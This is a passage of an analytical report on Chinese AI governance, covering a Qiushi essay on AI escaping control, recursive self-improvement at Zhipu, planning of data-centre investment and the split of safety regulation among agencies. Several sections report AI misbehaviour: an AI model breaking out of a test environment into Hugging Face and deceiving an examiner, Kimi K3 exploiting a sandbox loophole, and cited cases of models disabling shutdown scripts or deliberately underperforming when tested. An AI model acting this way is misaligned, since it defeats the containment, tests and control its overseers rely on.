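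This explains the Hugging Face break-in well, and it fits the deception too, since lying to an examiner is another means to an end. But it makes Zeng's remedy, better training in values, look a little easier than it is. OpenAI's researchers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, so a model with better training in values might have caused the same trouble. The test's containment also failed, which such training would not fix.

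### *Qiushi* on human survival

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an essay on the global governance of AI under the byline Qing Yuan (青原). In a paragraph on dangers that cross borders, Qing Yuan lists faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities, and weapons that could start a war by mistake. In the essay's most quoted sentence, Qing Yuan then warns that, "more alarming still", frontier models show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

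Qing Yuan gives no examples of the signs, but the Hugging Face break-in is an obvious candidate, as *Qiushi*'s website had discussed it at length in July. China also had its own case. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), which relies on the American firm Frontier Security, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 found a loophole in a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software.

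Most of the essay is about diplomacy. Qing Yuan argues that international rules take years to negotiate while AI changes in months, and that too many forums compete. Qing Yuan also argues that a few rich countries own 87 per cent of large models and attract 91 per cent of venture investment in AI. The proposals include shared tools for spotting deepfakes and software flaws, help for developing countries, room for companies to experiment, and red lines. Qing Yuan wants regulators to keep pace with the technology and never suggests that developers should slow down.

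The proposals are too weak for the danger the essay warns about. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan would begin with cooperation on less sensitive matters such as climate alerts, public health and disaster relief. That may build trust, but for years it would do nothing about a model escaping human control. The essay also calls for monitoring and emergency response, but it uses Xi's phrases and is as vague about them as he is.

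### How much the essay means

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The AI safety writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports Sheehan's view in *Trump on superintelligence*, along with the more cautious view that the essay may express the journal's opinion and not a change of policy.

*Qiushi* normally gives the post or institution of a named scholar or official, but it gave neither for Qing Yuan, so the name looks like a pseudonym. It could belong to the journal's editors, to officials elsewhere or to a single writer, so readers can safely conclude only that the editors of the Central Committee's journal approved the sentence.

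The editors seem to have approved the warning about human survival deliberately. On 27 November the journal's website reissued the first part of the essay as a separate article, with the warning unchanged. The editors left out the later parts, including the proposals for cooperation, and could easily have dropped the warning too if it had been published by mistake or had angered someone powerful.

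The idea was not new in official circles. A safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 already considered the possibility that a future AI could copy itself and compete with people for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website later mentioned risks to "human survival and development". Qing Yuan added the claim that the first signs have appeared, and made it in a journal that every senior official is supposed to read. Sheehan's description is therefore fair, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the leadership has just discovered the danger.

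Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, or rapid progress in general, rather than machines that improve themselves faster and faster. That reading would make the sentence less technical but hardly milder, because the threat to human survival is in the text under either translation.

The essay probably served both to support China's diplomats abroad and to let officials at home know that they may now discuss this danger openly. There is a good case for reading it as diplomacy, because it promotes China's new World AI Cooperation Organization and criticises countries that form exclusive clubs. It also appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, though the date proves little because *Qiushi* comes out on the 1st and 16th of each month. But a government that wants to impress Washington has better means than a long article in Chinese for Party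 officials. The reissue also came a week after the meeting and kept the alarming part while omitting most of the diplomacy.

The China Media Project warned in 2025 against assuming that China and the West mean the same thing by AI safety. Its example of this "imagined convergence" was a safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024. The *Qiushi* essay makes it harder to deny that some official writers share the Western worry about extinction. But Chen's essay, from two months earlier, is a reason to remain cautious. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that he did not mention human extinction.

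### "Fearmongering" from America

In early September 2026, three researchers at Anthropic warned that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and the company's chief executive called for slower development. Chinese officials dismissed such warnings as "fearmongering" and, according to Thorbecke, saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper owned by *People's Daily*, attacked Anthropic's proposal as a Cold War tactic. But the same newspaper had reported the researchers' warning to Chinese readers in some detail on 10 September, as a translation by Cowhig shows.

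These reactions are less contradictory than they look, because people can believe in a danger and still distrust whoever proposes the remedy. Zhong Yan's July commentary does both. It cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely, notes Yann LeCun's scepticism, and concludes that more and more people regard the risk as real. It then faults the United States for a market-led approach that pays too little attention to safety, and the European Union for regulating so strictly that innovation suffers. Zhong Yan argues that China should respond by governing AI faster, not by refusing to develop it.

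Chinese suspicion of the American proposals is understandable, because a pause favors whoever is ahead when it begins, and the companies that asked for one were ahead. But a warning can be true whatever the motive behind it, and officials who called it fearmongering in September will find that hard to reconcile with the *Qiushi* essay of November. Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox also makes it hard for them to treat the problem as an American one.

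Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI, which trails the leaders, was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that Americans were debating. He said that developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance. He is probably right that people take a danger more seriously after seeing it themselves, but as a policy this means waiting for an accident. Huawei also sells the chips on which faster development would depend.

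### Laboratories that want AI to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps to build a better one, which then does the same. It is the process behind most predictions of an intelligence explosion, and Chinese developers discuss it mainly as a goal. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies set out five stages towards recursive self-improvement in a report called "The Last AI Built by Humans" (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026).

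Zhipu's Tang Jie has given the fullest account of how recursive self-improvement works in practice. In a long post that month, summarised in 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), he wrote that it was still far off but "the smallest loop already exists". He said his company's GLM-5.3-Flash had spent two weeks improving the software that runs the model, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, and had tripled the amount of work the system could handle.

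Tang found that the AI agents got stuck on working out why a change had made things worse, not on writing code. A 20 per cent fall in speed, for example, does not show which part of the system is at fault, and a full test takes hours. His engineers therefore built small, quick tests that showed whether a calculation was correct, where the time went and which option was faster under which conditions. Using these tests, the agents cut the share of time lost to one kind of data transfer from over 30 per cent to under 1 per cent.

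People still set the goals, build the tests and review every high-risk change at Zhipu, so this loop stays within the limit that Yao and his co-signatories proposed. The company intends to go further and, according to jacquesthibs, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". It plans to train that model in environments that the current one has built, on data that models largely generate and check, with people inspecting samples. Zhipu had just raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60 per cent of it for self-improvement.

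*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang regards self-improvement as a critical path to general intelligence and also as a source of new risks for human oversight. Others sound more relaxed. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", a more practical concern than extinction. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in human-level AI but not yet in AI far beyond it. If so, they would naturally see self-improvement as a way to save engineers' time.

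Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate how far along China is in this work, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

Zhipu's loop could become an explosion if each round of improvement took less time than the last. In a hypothetical example, the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, so any number of rounds would fit within twenty-four months. If each round instead took longer because the easy improvements had already been made, progress would slow down. Zhipu's result doesn't show which is more likely, because a large gain in the first two weeks may simply mean that the original software was poor.

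If human review is added to the first case and takes a month per round, there can be at most one round a month, which leaves time to notice that something has gone wrong. But by the fifth round the machines need only about three weeks for their part, so a company that dropped the review would finish the round in less than half the time. Keeping the review therefore slows a company down the most just as the systems become hardest to understand.

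## What central planning of AI investment can correct

China's central government has much more practice correcting wasted investment than controlling powerful AI. It has fought overcapacity in steel, coal and other industries for decades, and the NDRC can use planning documents, project approvals, bond quotas and state banks to steer what localities build. These tools may work better for steel mills than for computing centres, whose chips lose value within a few years.

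### What coordination would require

Officials can stop provinces from building for the same customers only if they know how much computing those customers will buy, of what kind and where, and have the power to refuse projects. Localities must also expect to bear the loss if a data centre stays empty, and their leaders must not earn promotion simply for building it.

Good demand forecasts are hard to get because they usually come from the province or company that wants to build. Officials could instead require signed contracts for perhaps half of a data centre's capacity before construction starts. This would catch the weakest projects, though a local government could get round the rule by having its own companies sign.

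Making localities bear their losses is also difficult. In the invented example of 31 provinces, the number of centres fell to 12 once each province paid the full cost of its own. But that works only if lenders believe the central government won't rescue borrowers. If one local financing vehicle defaults, investors may charge all the others more, including those in provinces that built nothing. Lenders know that this gives the central government a strong reason to rescue the borrower.

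### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The National People's Congress adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, counts 52 mentions of AI in the document, up from six in the previous plan.

*China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), the full text from the gazette of the congress's Standing Committee, has chapters on supplying computing power, models and data, and on using AI throughout the economy. The planners want full implementation of AI Plus and list uses for each of its six fields, from seed breeding to power grid control, without adoption targets. They also want researchers to explore paths to AGI, a term absent from the 2025 AI Plus document. This addition gives some support to Johnson's view that Beijing's ambitions go beyond practical applications.

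The main instruction on computing is to coordinate where facilities are built and to build them in an orderly way (统筹布局、有序建设). The planners want the national hubs to grow faster. Other regions may develop computing "moderately" if they have the right conditions and users who need very fast responses. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that this reasserts central authority over where capacity gets built.

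Schaefer also points to the planners' support for public cloud services. A state company that rents computing from Alibaba or Huawei doesn't need its own small data centre. She cites CAICT's estimate that cloud utilisation is about 28 per cent in China and roughly 60 per cent in the United States, and attributes the gap to state firms and agencies that preferred to run their own machines.

She is probably right about the planners' intention, but the chapter on computing sets no limit on national capacity and doesn't name any province that should go without computing centers. It also doesn't define the right conditions, so any province can claim to have them. Elsewhere the planners tell governments to avoid building too far ahead of need, and promise a list of permitted and forbidden ways to attract companies. If that list bans the subsidies that draw firms to unsuitable places, it could reduce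 duplication more than the chapter on computing does.

Paul Triolo writes in the same forum that five-year plans long ago became high-level guidance. Officials therefore have to use approvals and money to make anyone follow them. Better siting would also leave a larger risk in place. Shortly before the plan was adopted, Rebecca Arcesati wrote in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that embracing AI so completely does not guarantee success.

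### Four trillion yuan or $295 billion?

Two figures are circulating for investment in the planned computing network. *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (Liu, 2026) reports that the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, gave the larger figure, 4 trillion yuan, at a press conference on 31 July. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relays the smaller figure, $295bn, from a June Bloomberg story. An official plan for the information and communications industry, released in September, contains a third figure that is easy to confuse with Jiang's.

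| Sum | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 trillion yuan (about $590 billion) | Estimate by unnamed institutions, quoted by the NDRC | New direct investment in the computing network, 2026–30 |
| 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Draft NDRC plan, described by anonymous sources | AI data centres, linked into one grid by 2028 and mostly run by state telecom companies |
| 3.8 trillion yuan | Indicator in an official industry plan | Information infrastructure in general, 2026–30 |

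The $295 billion is therefore about half of the 4 trillion yuan, not a conversion of it. The two may overlap, because the NDRC is behind both and they cover roughly the same years. The draft could be the state-led core of a larger total that includes private companies, but Jiang did not connect the two in his reported remarks. Unlike his estimate, the draft would also require Chinese suppliers to provide at least 80 per cent of the core technology.

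*Securities Times*' *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026) quotes Jiang as saying that companies make most investment in computing, so the 4 trillion yuan is not a state budget either. The sum averages 800 billion yuan a year, less than the 932 billion that Rhodium Group forecasts for investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. If Rhodium's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right and both estimates count the same things, more than half of the 4 trillion will have been spent after two years. Spending would then have to fall to about 620 billion yuan a year to stay within the total. The institutions probably counted investment more narrowly or expected slower growth.

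### Does so large a plan restrain local building?

At the same press conference, according to *Securities Times*, Jiang warned against rushing to build the network and asked for supply to match demand. But he also presented the network as a way to expand domestic demand. It is one of six infrastructure networks, along with water, power grids, communications, urban pipes and logistics, that the Politburo told officials in April to strengthen. Liu reports that the NDRC wants plans for these networks turned into physical construction as soon as possible. A local official who hears both messages will find it easier to build quickly, and to prove it, than to show restraint.

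The government also needs the construction. Infrastructure investment fell by 4.2 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Infrastructure Investment Slows as Focus Shifts to Power Grids, Computing Networks* (2026). Railway investment grew by 1.3 per cent over that period, but highway and waterway investment fell by 9.3 per cent in the first eight months. Builders are looking for other work, and in June the chairman of China Railway Group urged his company to seize opportunities in computing infrastructure and other fields.

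State television treated the announcement of 4 trillion yuan as good news for investors, and it doesn't seem to have made anybody cautious. China Central Television's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia signed 13 computing projects worth 136.1 billion yuan in August, the month after Jiang spoke. One region thus signed projects worth 3.4 per cent of the five-year estimate in a single month. These may be good projects, since the region has cheap renewable power and planners want data centres there, but some may never be built.

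Chongqing shows that regions can cooperate and still add computing capacity. In a plan of 15 June 2026, the Chongqing Municipal Government set a target of 100 EFLOPS of intelligent computing for 2027, about 4.6 per cent of the national total in June 2026. The city also supports a cluster of at least ten thousand cards at a base in Xinjiang, in the far west, which would serve users in Chongqing. The central government recommends this kind of division of labour.

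So far the national programme has encouraged more construction than it has prevented. Its most prominent figure is a growth estimate, and officials have published no corresponding ceiling. In October another national plan, for the use of information technology, called for faster construction of the computing network and a better layout, according to Yicai. The planners evidently think these two goals are compatible.

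### Approvals, bonds and bank loans

Projects that governments pay for need approval from planning offices. A company that builds a data centre with its own money usually only has to register it, although it also needs land, a power connection and a review of its energy use. Central officials can therefore delay one very large centre more easily than several small ones, and much of the idle capacity is in small centres.

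The energy rules also test efficiency, not demand. The industry plan requires new large computing centres to reach a power usage effectiveness below 1.2 by 2030. This is a centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so at 1.2, cooling and other services add 20 per cent to the equipment's use. A developer can submit a design that meets the standard without having any customers.

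The government promises in the Five-Year Plan to revise the list of company projects that need its permission. Adding computing centres above a certain size would let officials block them. But the planners mention the revision as part of an effort to make approvals more efficient, which suggests a shorter list.

Bond quotas limit how much a province borrows more than they limit what it builds. A province can spend its special-bond quota on sewers or chips, and its financing vehicles can borrow outside the quota. Central planners want to improve a scheme under which some provinces vet their own bond-financed projects. Letting provinces vet their own projects saves time, but it leaves the decision with officials who want the project.

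Bank credit is potentially the strongest tool, because the state controls the largest banks and could tell them to stop lending to centres without customers. At present, however, the banks are under pressure to lend more. Triolo reports that some major banks aim to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30 per cent. According to *Economic Information Daily*, a Xinhua newspaper, the Bank of China and its partners have promised the computing industry at least 300 billion yuan by 2030, including support for at least 100 important computing centres. Because the promise sets a minimum number of centres, bankers have more reason to find projects than to turn them down.

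### A network that trades computing power

The national computing network is the most original of the tools. Gao Wen, whose laboratory in Shenzhen works on the idea, told Xinhua that computing should become as easy to use as electricity. A customer submits a job, a platform searches the country for suitable idle chips, and fast cables carry the data there and the results back. Until now, regions mostly built for themselves and followed different technical standards, which left what Xinhua calls "computing islands".

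The network has eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Xinhua describes a node in Zhengzhou, in central China, that runs tens of thousands of Chinese chips for users in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. A vice-president of the company there says shifting work between centres and away from busy hours raised utilisation across the network from below 50 per cent to full load. His company gains from such claims, and full load is far above the national averages, so the claim probably holds only for a well-run part of the system.

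An example with invented numbers shows what trade can do. A western and an eastern province each have 100 units of computing, but western customers want 30 units and eastern customers want 150.

| Situation | Capacity | Capacity in use | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| All 50 units of unmet eastern demand can move west | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Only 20 of the 50 can move | 200 | 150 | 75% |
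| Only 20 can move, and the west adds 100 units | 300 | 150 | 50% |

How much computing work can move depends on network delay, software and chips. Computing is less interchangeable than electricity, because a program written for Nvidia's chips may not run on the chips in the west. The last row shows another danger. A network that finds outside customers for idle centres gives every province a new argument for building, and if provinces overestimate this trade, utilisation can end up lower than it was without any trade.

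The monitoring may prove more useful than the trading, because it gives central officials figures that don't depend on local reports. But it doesn't yet cover every centre, and the owners of those it misses may have the most to hide. By July about 70 per cent of the country's intelligent computing was connected to the national monitoring platform, according to Xinhua. In September the overseas edition of *People's Daily* put the share at over 60 per cent, presumably because it counted all kinds of computing.

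MIIT is automating its monitoring and supports the China Computing Platform, where suppliers offer more than 2,000 computing products. The National Data Administration has also made monitoring and dispatch for the national network a priority. If the two agencies define utilisation differently, the central government will have duplicated its efforts, and local officials will be able to choose whichever figure makes them look better.

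Even complete monitoring would cover only existing centres. The NDRC could use it to learn that a city's three centres are half empty, which is a good reason to refuse a fourth, but the NDRC would still have to refuse it. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, told *Economic Information Daily* that the focus of policy had shifted from building computing facilities to whether officials can see and direct the capacity and whether companies use it.

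### Appeals to local leaders

Fu reports that an August 2025 *People's Daily* commentary urged localities to "play to their unique strengths" and "pursue differentiated paths". Fu cites the same day's issue for Xi's question to the provinces, so the commentary was probably meant to explain his remark. Such appeals are easy to make, and a cautious official can quote them when turning down a project, but nobody loses a job for ignoring them.

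The commentary's model was Zhejiang, a rich coastal province that is home to Alibaba and DeepSeek and has private companies that can pay for AI. A poor inland province can't copy those conditions, and its leaders may conclude that they need an AI industry first.

Changing how the Party judges officials would have more effect than appealing to them. In 2026 the Party has been running an education campaign on the "correct view of political achievements" (正确政绩观), for which Beijing's education authorities compiled a reader of Xi's speeches and Party documents. But the Five-Year Plan contains only a general promise to improve performance evaluation. Under a stronger rule, the Party would judge leaders on a centre's finances three years after it opened, even if they had moved to another post. Until a rule like this exists, AI Plus adoption targets will probably matter more to ambitious officials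 than study sessions.

### What the steel campaign achieved

Central orders can remove surplus capacity when the government backs them fully, as China's campaign in steel and coal shows. In February 2016 the State Council set out to cut 100 to 150 million tonnes of annual steelmaking capacity within five years. It gave provinces quotas, sent inspectors, punished officials who protected banned mills, and set aside 100 billion yuan for displaced workers in steel and coal. Prices and profits recovered, and by the end of 2018 the government reported that it had removed more than 150 million tonnes, two years early.

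Steel production nevertheless rose from about 800 million tonnes in 2015 to more than 1 billion in 2020. Part of the increase was statistical, because licensed mills took over customers from illegal furnaces whose output had been missing from official figures. Many of the closures also removed little production. Greenpeace and the Chinese consultancy Custeel estimated in 2017 that 73 per cent of the steel capacity cut in the first year was already idle, and that operating capacity had grown. Companies could also build new furnaces if they closed old ones, until the government suspended these exchanges in January 2020 because the rules were not working properly.

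The campaign closed plants and helped the surviving mills earn money. It was much less successful at limiting production, because each mill gained from expanding and the government was encouraging the construction that used the steel.

The government could close computing centres without a large fund for displaced workers, because a typical local centre employs only a few dozen people. But closing one recovers very little of the money spent on its chips. The steel campaign came about seven years after the stimulus of 2008 and 2009 set off a wave of building. After a similar delay, most AI chips would be worthless, so central officials would have to act before construction, when they have only forecasts to go by.

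A quota would also be harder to define for computing power than for steel, where a tonne of capacity means roughly the same thing from year to year. If officials set quotas in EFLOPS, a locality could meet its quota by scrapping old chips that nobody used and then installing new ones, much as steel companies exchanged furnaces.

### Universities and companies

Coordination problems also affect the movement of staff between universities and companies. In July 2021 Xue Lan complained that everybody encouraged the two to work together, but in practice this often failed. He said universities usually let a professor take a temporary post in industry, but often refuse people who want to come back from a company. They also have difficulty bringing in teachers from industry, because teaching requires various approvals. An engineer who has spent five years training large models may therefore be unable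 to teach students how to do it.

Later evidence that Fu collected suggests the problem has persisted. In a survey by researchers at Nanjing University, nearly 58 per cent of companies said conventional university teaching didn't meet their needs, and about 54 per cent saw no stable channel for communicating and consulting with universities. The survey covers only the companies' views, and employers in most countries complain about graduates. The second figure is more informative, because a company without a regular contact at a university can't easily explain what it needs.

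Ben Murphy of Georgetown University told DigiChina that a much larger share of research breakthroughs comes from state universities and institutes in China than in competing countries such as the United States. The previous five-year plan had a single call to strengthen companies' role in innovation, while the new one has a chapter on it. Murphy takes this as a tacit admission that the gap between researchers and companies is getting worse.

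The planners propose better rules for researchers who take leave to start a business or hold a second post, according to Euclera's English translation. These rules would mainly help people leave universities. Xue complained mainly about movement into universities. For this, the planners promise to change staff quotas, pay, academic titles and promotion, and to give employers more freedom to assess candidates. They also want applied research to depend more on user feedback.

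Central planning has a better chance of working here than with computing centres. The government runs most of the universities and wrote many of the rules that block movement, so it can change them without forecasting demand. But the planners also want AI courses to expand exceptionally fast. If universities all add them at once, they may produce more of the graduates that companies already find poorly prepared.

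### Letting the market decide

According to a summary by the financial site JRJ, the November 2026 *Study Times* article against a headlong rush proposes that the market should play the "decisive role" in allocating resources, while the government uses macroeconomic control to prevent disorder. China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) reports that the NDRC also used the phrase "decisive role" about the computing network in June. The article's argument is therefore close to official policy, and the phrase has been standard Party language since 2013.

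The case for leaving AI investment to companies is that companies spending their own money look for customers first and stop investing when they can't find any. They also know more than a ministry about which chips their customers want. Companies can still copy one another, but unlike provinces they can go bankrupt.

But letting the market decide would require the same hard limits on local borrowing that central planning does. Asking local governments to respect the market is not enough while they can borrow through their own companies and expect a bailout, because a project can then look commercial while taxpayers carry the risk. The state also owns many of the largest investors in computing.

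One measure in the Five-Year Plan could serve both approaches. It supports governments in buying computing services or renting capacity to meet demand, which doesn't require them to build their own centres. A city that wants to help its small companies could pay for the computing time they use at any centre in the country. Officials could see from the bills how much demand there was, and the city would not own unused chips.

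## How safety regulation is divided among agencies and provinces

A city that has to pay its own bills will probably stop building data centres that nobody uses. Market pressure does less to prevent AI accidents, because a company that releases a dangerous model bears only part of the harm. China therefore relies on regulators, but it has no general AI law. At least six central bodies share responsibility for AI safety, and most of them also have to promote the technology.

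### Who does what

| Body | Control | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Registers public-facing AI services, polices their content and guides the national safety framework | Co-wrote a 2026 policy on spreading AI agents |
| MIIT | Regulates the industry and runs a database of software flaws | Pushes AI in manufacturing and supports computing suppliers |
| NDRC | Co-signed the rules on generative AI and speaks for the planned AI law | Coordinates AI Plus |
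| Ministry of Science and Technology | Issues ethical norms | Funds research and led the 2017 national AI plan |
| MSS | Investigates spying and warns of political and technical threats | Little direct role |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Oversees standards | Uses standards to spread AI through industry |

The lead on AI policy has passed from one agency to another. According to Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment paper, the science ministry ran AI policy after 2017, while the CAC was marginal. The CAC took over around 2020, by which time algorithms were choosing news and videos for hundreds of millions of people. The NDRC gained influence after ChatGPT appeared. It was the second of seven agencies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC, and the order of signatures is one measure of influence in Chinese government.

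Party commissions stand above the ministries. The CAC and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission are the same body under two names. The National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, covers threats to the state, and a Central Science and Technology Commission has overseen research policy since 2023. A commission can settle a dispute between ministries of equal rank, but it works in secret and has time only for the most important disputes. Chen Yixin's call for closer coordination among departments suggests that many problems remain unsettled.

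The same government body often both promotes AI and controls its risks. MIIT's research institute CAICT tests models for security risks and also publishes forecasts for the industry that sells them. Standards serve both purposes too. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 of the 78 standards cover general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and factories. The market regulator describes the second group as a means of getting AI used on a large scale.

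The legal scholar Angela Zhang has argued that the Chinese state makes AI policy while also investing in, supplying, buying from and regulating the industry, and that tensions between these roles shape the rules. An agency close to the industry is less likely to demand something technically impossible, but it is also less likely to stop a product that its own colleagues have promised to spread.

### One chatbot's path through the rules

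Under the generative AI rules of August 2023, a company must register a new chatbot's model and pass a security assessment before releasing the chatbot to the public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes two parts to the assessment. The company documents that its training data were lawful, that its staff labelled the data correctly and that it has a plan for monitoring the chatbot in use. It also tests the model for 31 risks, including forbidden content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of individual rights and unreliable answers.

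The national standard that lists the 31 risks is formally a recommendation, but a company still has to pass the assessment, so ignoring the standard would be unwise. Political content gets special attention, and CAC teams have audited how often models give acceptable answers to sensitive questions.

After release, the company has to label the chatbot's output. Since September 2025 this has meant a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file's metadata. Chatbots that act as human-like companions also fall under April 2026 rules. A policy that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 covers chatbots that can carry out tasks as agents.

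The company should also prepare for accidents. Guidelines from September 2025 divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of what users type and what the model answers. A ChatGPT answer on Chinese AI policy, published by Cowhig, puts the deadline for reporting some serious cybersecurity incidents at one to four hours, though it is weak evidence for the exact deadlines. The answer also makes the good point that companies tell regulators much more than the public register shows, so officials may know about an accident that other developers never hear of and can't learn from.

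The same answer gives a total of 748 registered generative AI services by the end of 2025. Singer and Sheehan count 64 registrations in 2023 and 238 in 2024, so regulators would have approved about 446 in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. The CAC may have become more efficient or may be looking less closely at each model.

### What the rules leave out

The 2023 rules apply only to services for the public. A company can train a model, use it to write software and let it help build its successor without registering anything. Zhipu's agents, for example, spent two weeks improving the software that runs their own model. A model that breaks out of a developer's test environment, as Kimi K3 did, may do so before the company has asked for permission to release it. The registration system therefore does not cover the stage at which loss of control may be most likely.

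The standard's tests also have no risk category for a model's most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or copying itself to other computers. Yet in a February 2024 draft, officials had told developers to pay close attention to AI that replicates itself, writes malicious software or helps to make biological or chemical weapons.

Chinese institutes do test for some of these abilities. In November 2025 CAICT reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and rated two of them high-risk. It was concerned, among other things, about how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code. But CAICT published this as research, and a developer does not need a good result to register a chatbot.

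Registration works best when one company controls the service and can correct it on request, but several of China's best models are open. Once a developer has published a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't fix every copy.

| Instrument | Current version | Legal force | Most severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules | August 2023 | Binding | No specific tests |
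| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | Government plan | "AI security" incidents on the list for monitoring |
| Security standard for generative AI | April 2025 | Recommended | No tests for dangerous abilities among the 31 risks |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI | September 2025 | Guidance | AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering and back doors |
| Cybersecurity Law | Amended October 2025 | Binding | General language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
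| AI Safety Governance Framework | 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Loss of control, deception and autonomous attacks |

The severe risks appear in most detail in the document with the least force.

### The safety framework

That document comes from Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The committee works under the CAC's guidance and has issued a new version each September since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists a research academy and the CAC's technical support centre among the bodies that helped write the latest version.

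TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists models that take permissions and outside resources without authority, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and of others that deliberately performed badly when they noticed a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. This last example fits the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so the committee apparently put an American accident into Chinese guidance within about two months.

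The drafters go further than most earlier official texts. They write that AI already shows signs of accelerating self-improvement, and that people should be alert to the possibility that its development will exceed their foresight and control. They also want research on common principles for catastrophic risks. But they call promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and they list export controls by "individual countries" among the security risks, evidently a complaint about the United States.

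Companies are free to disregard the framework, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, argued in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it still matters, because regulators can use it as a benchmark and customers will trust companies that follow it. A benchmark is useful only if someone tests against it, though, and testing is incomplete. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical support centre said that China urgently needs routine professional tests for polluted training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. Wang also called for better coordination where AI risks overlap with data security and personal privacy. Wang's centre helped to write the framework, so his comments are good evidence that its drafters know how much is missing.

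### Planning for an emergency before it happens

China has a well-practised system for handling other disasters. Its Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025, the central authorities listed AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers the country should monitor.

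Unlike earthquake monitors, AI regulators mostly don't yet know what to measure. Zhang and colleagues propose filling this gap with frontier safety policies, an idea Anthropic introduced in 2023. In such a policy, a developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through an attack on a power grid, it will restrict access and protect the weights from theft before continuing.

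The proposal uses the existing register. To register, a company would have to hold such a policy, with several thresholds above its current model's abilities, and pass tests for catastrophic risks as well as the 31 risks already covered. Regulators could use tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed. The plan is practical because it adds to a procedure that companies and officials already know.

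Companies' record on voluntary commitments supports making the policies compulsory. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none has done so, and neither have five of the other 17 signatories. The consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

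Tying the requirement to registration is convenient, but companies register a model in order to release it, so the requirement would not cover models they keep for internal use unless officials also demanded tests during development. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their method works only for dangers that people can foresee and measure, it depends on honest companies and good tests, and it does little once an emergency has begun.

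### An AI safety institute that does not test models

The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to Britain's AI safety institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. But when Singer and colleagues studied the association in June 2025, it did no testing. Its main task was to represent China in international discussions. It had launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris, and its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University.

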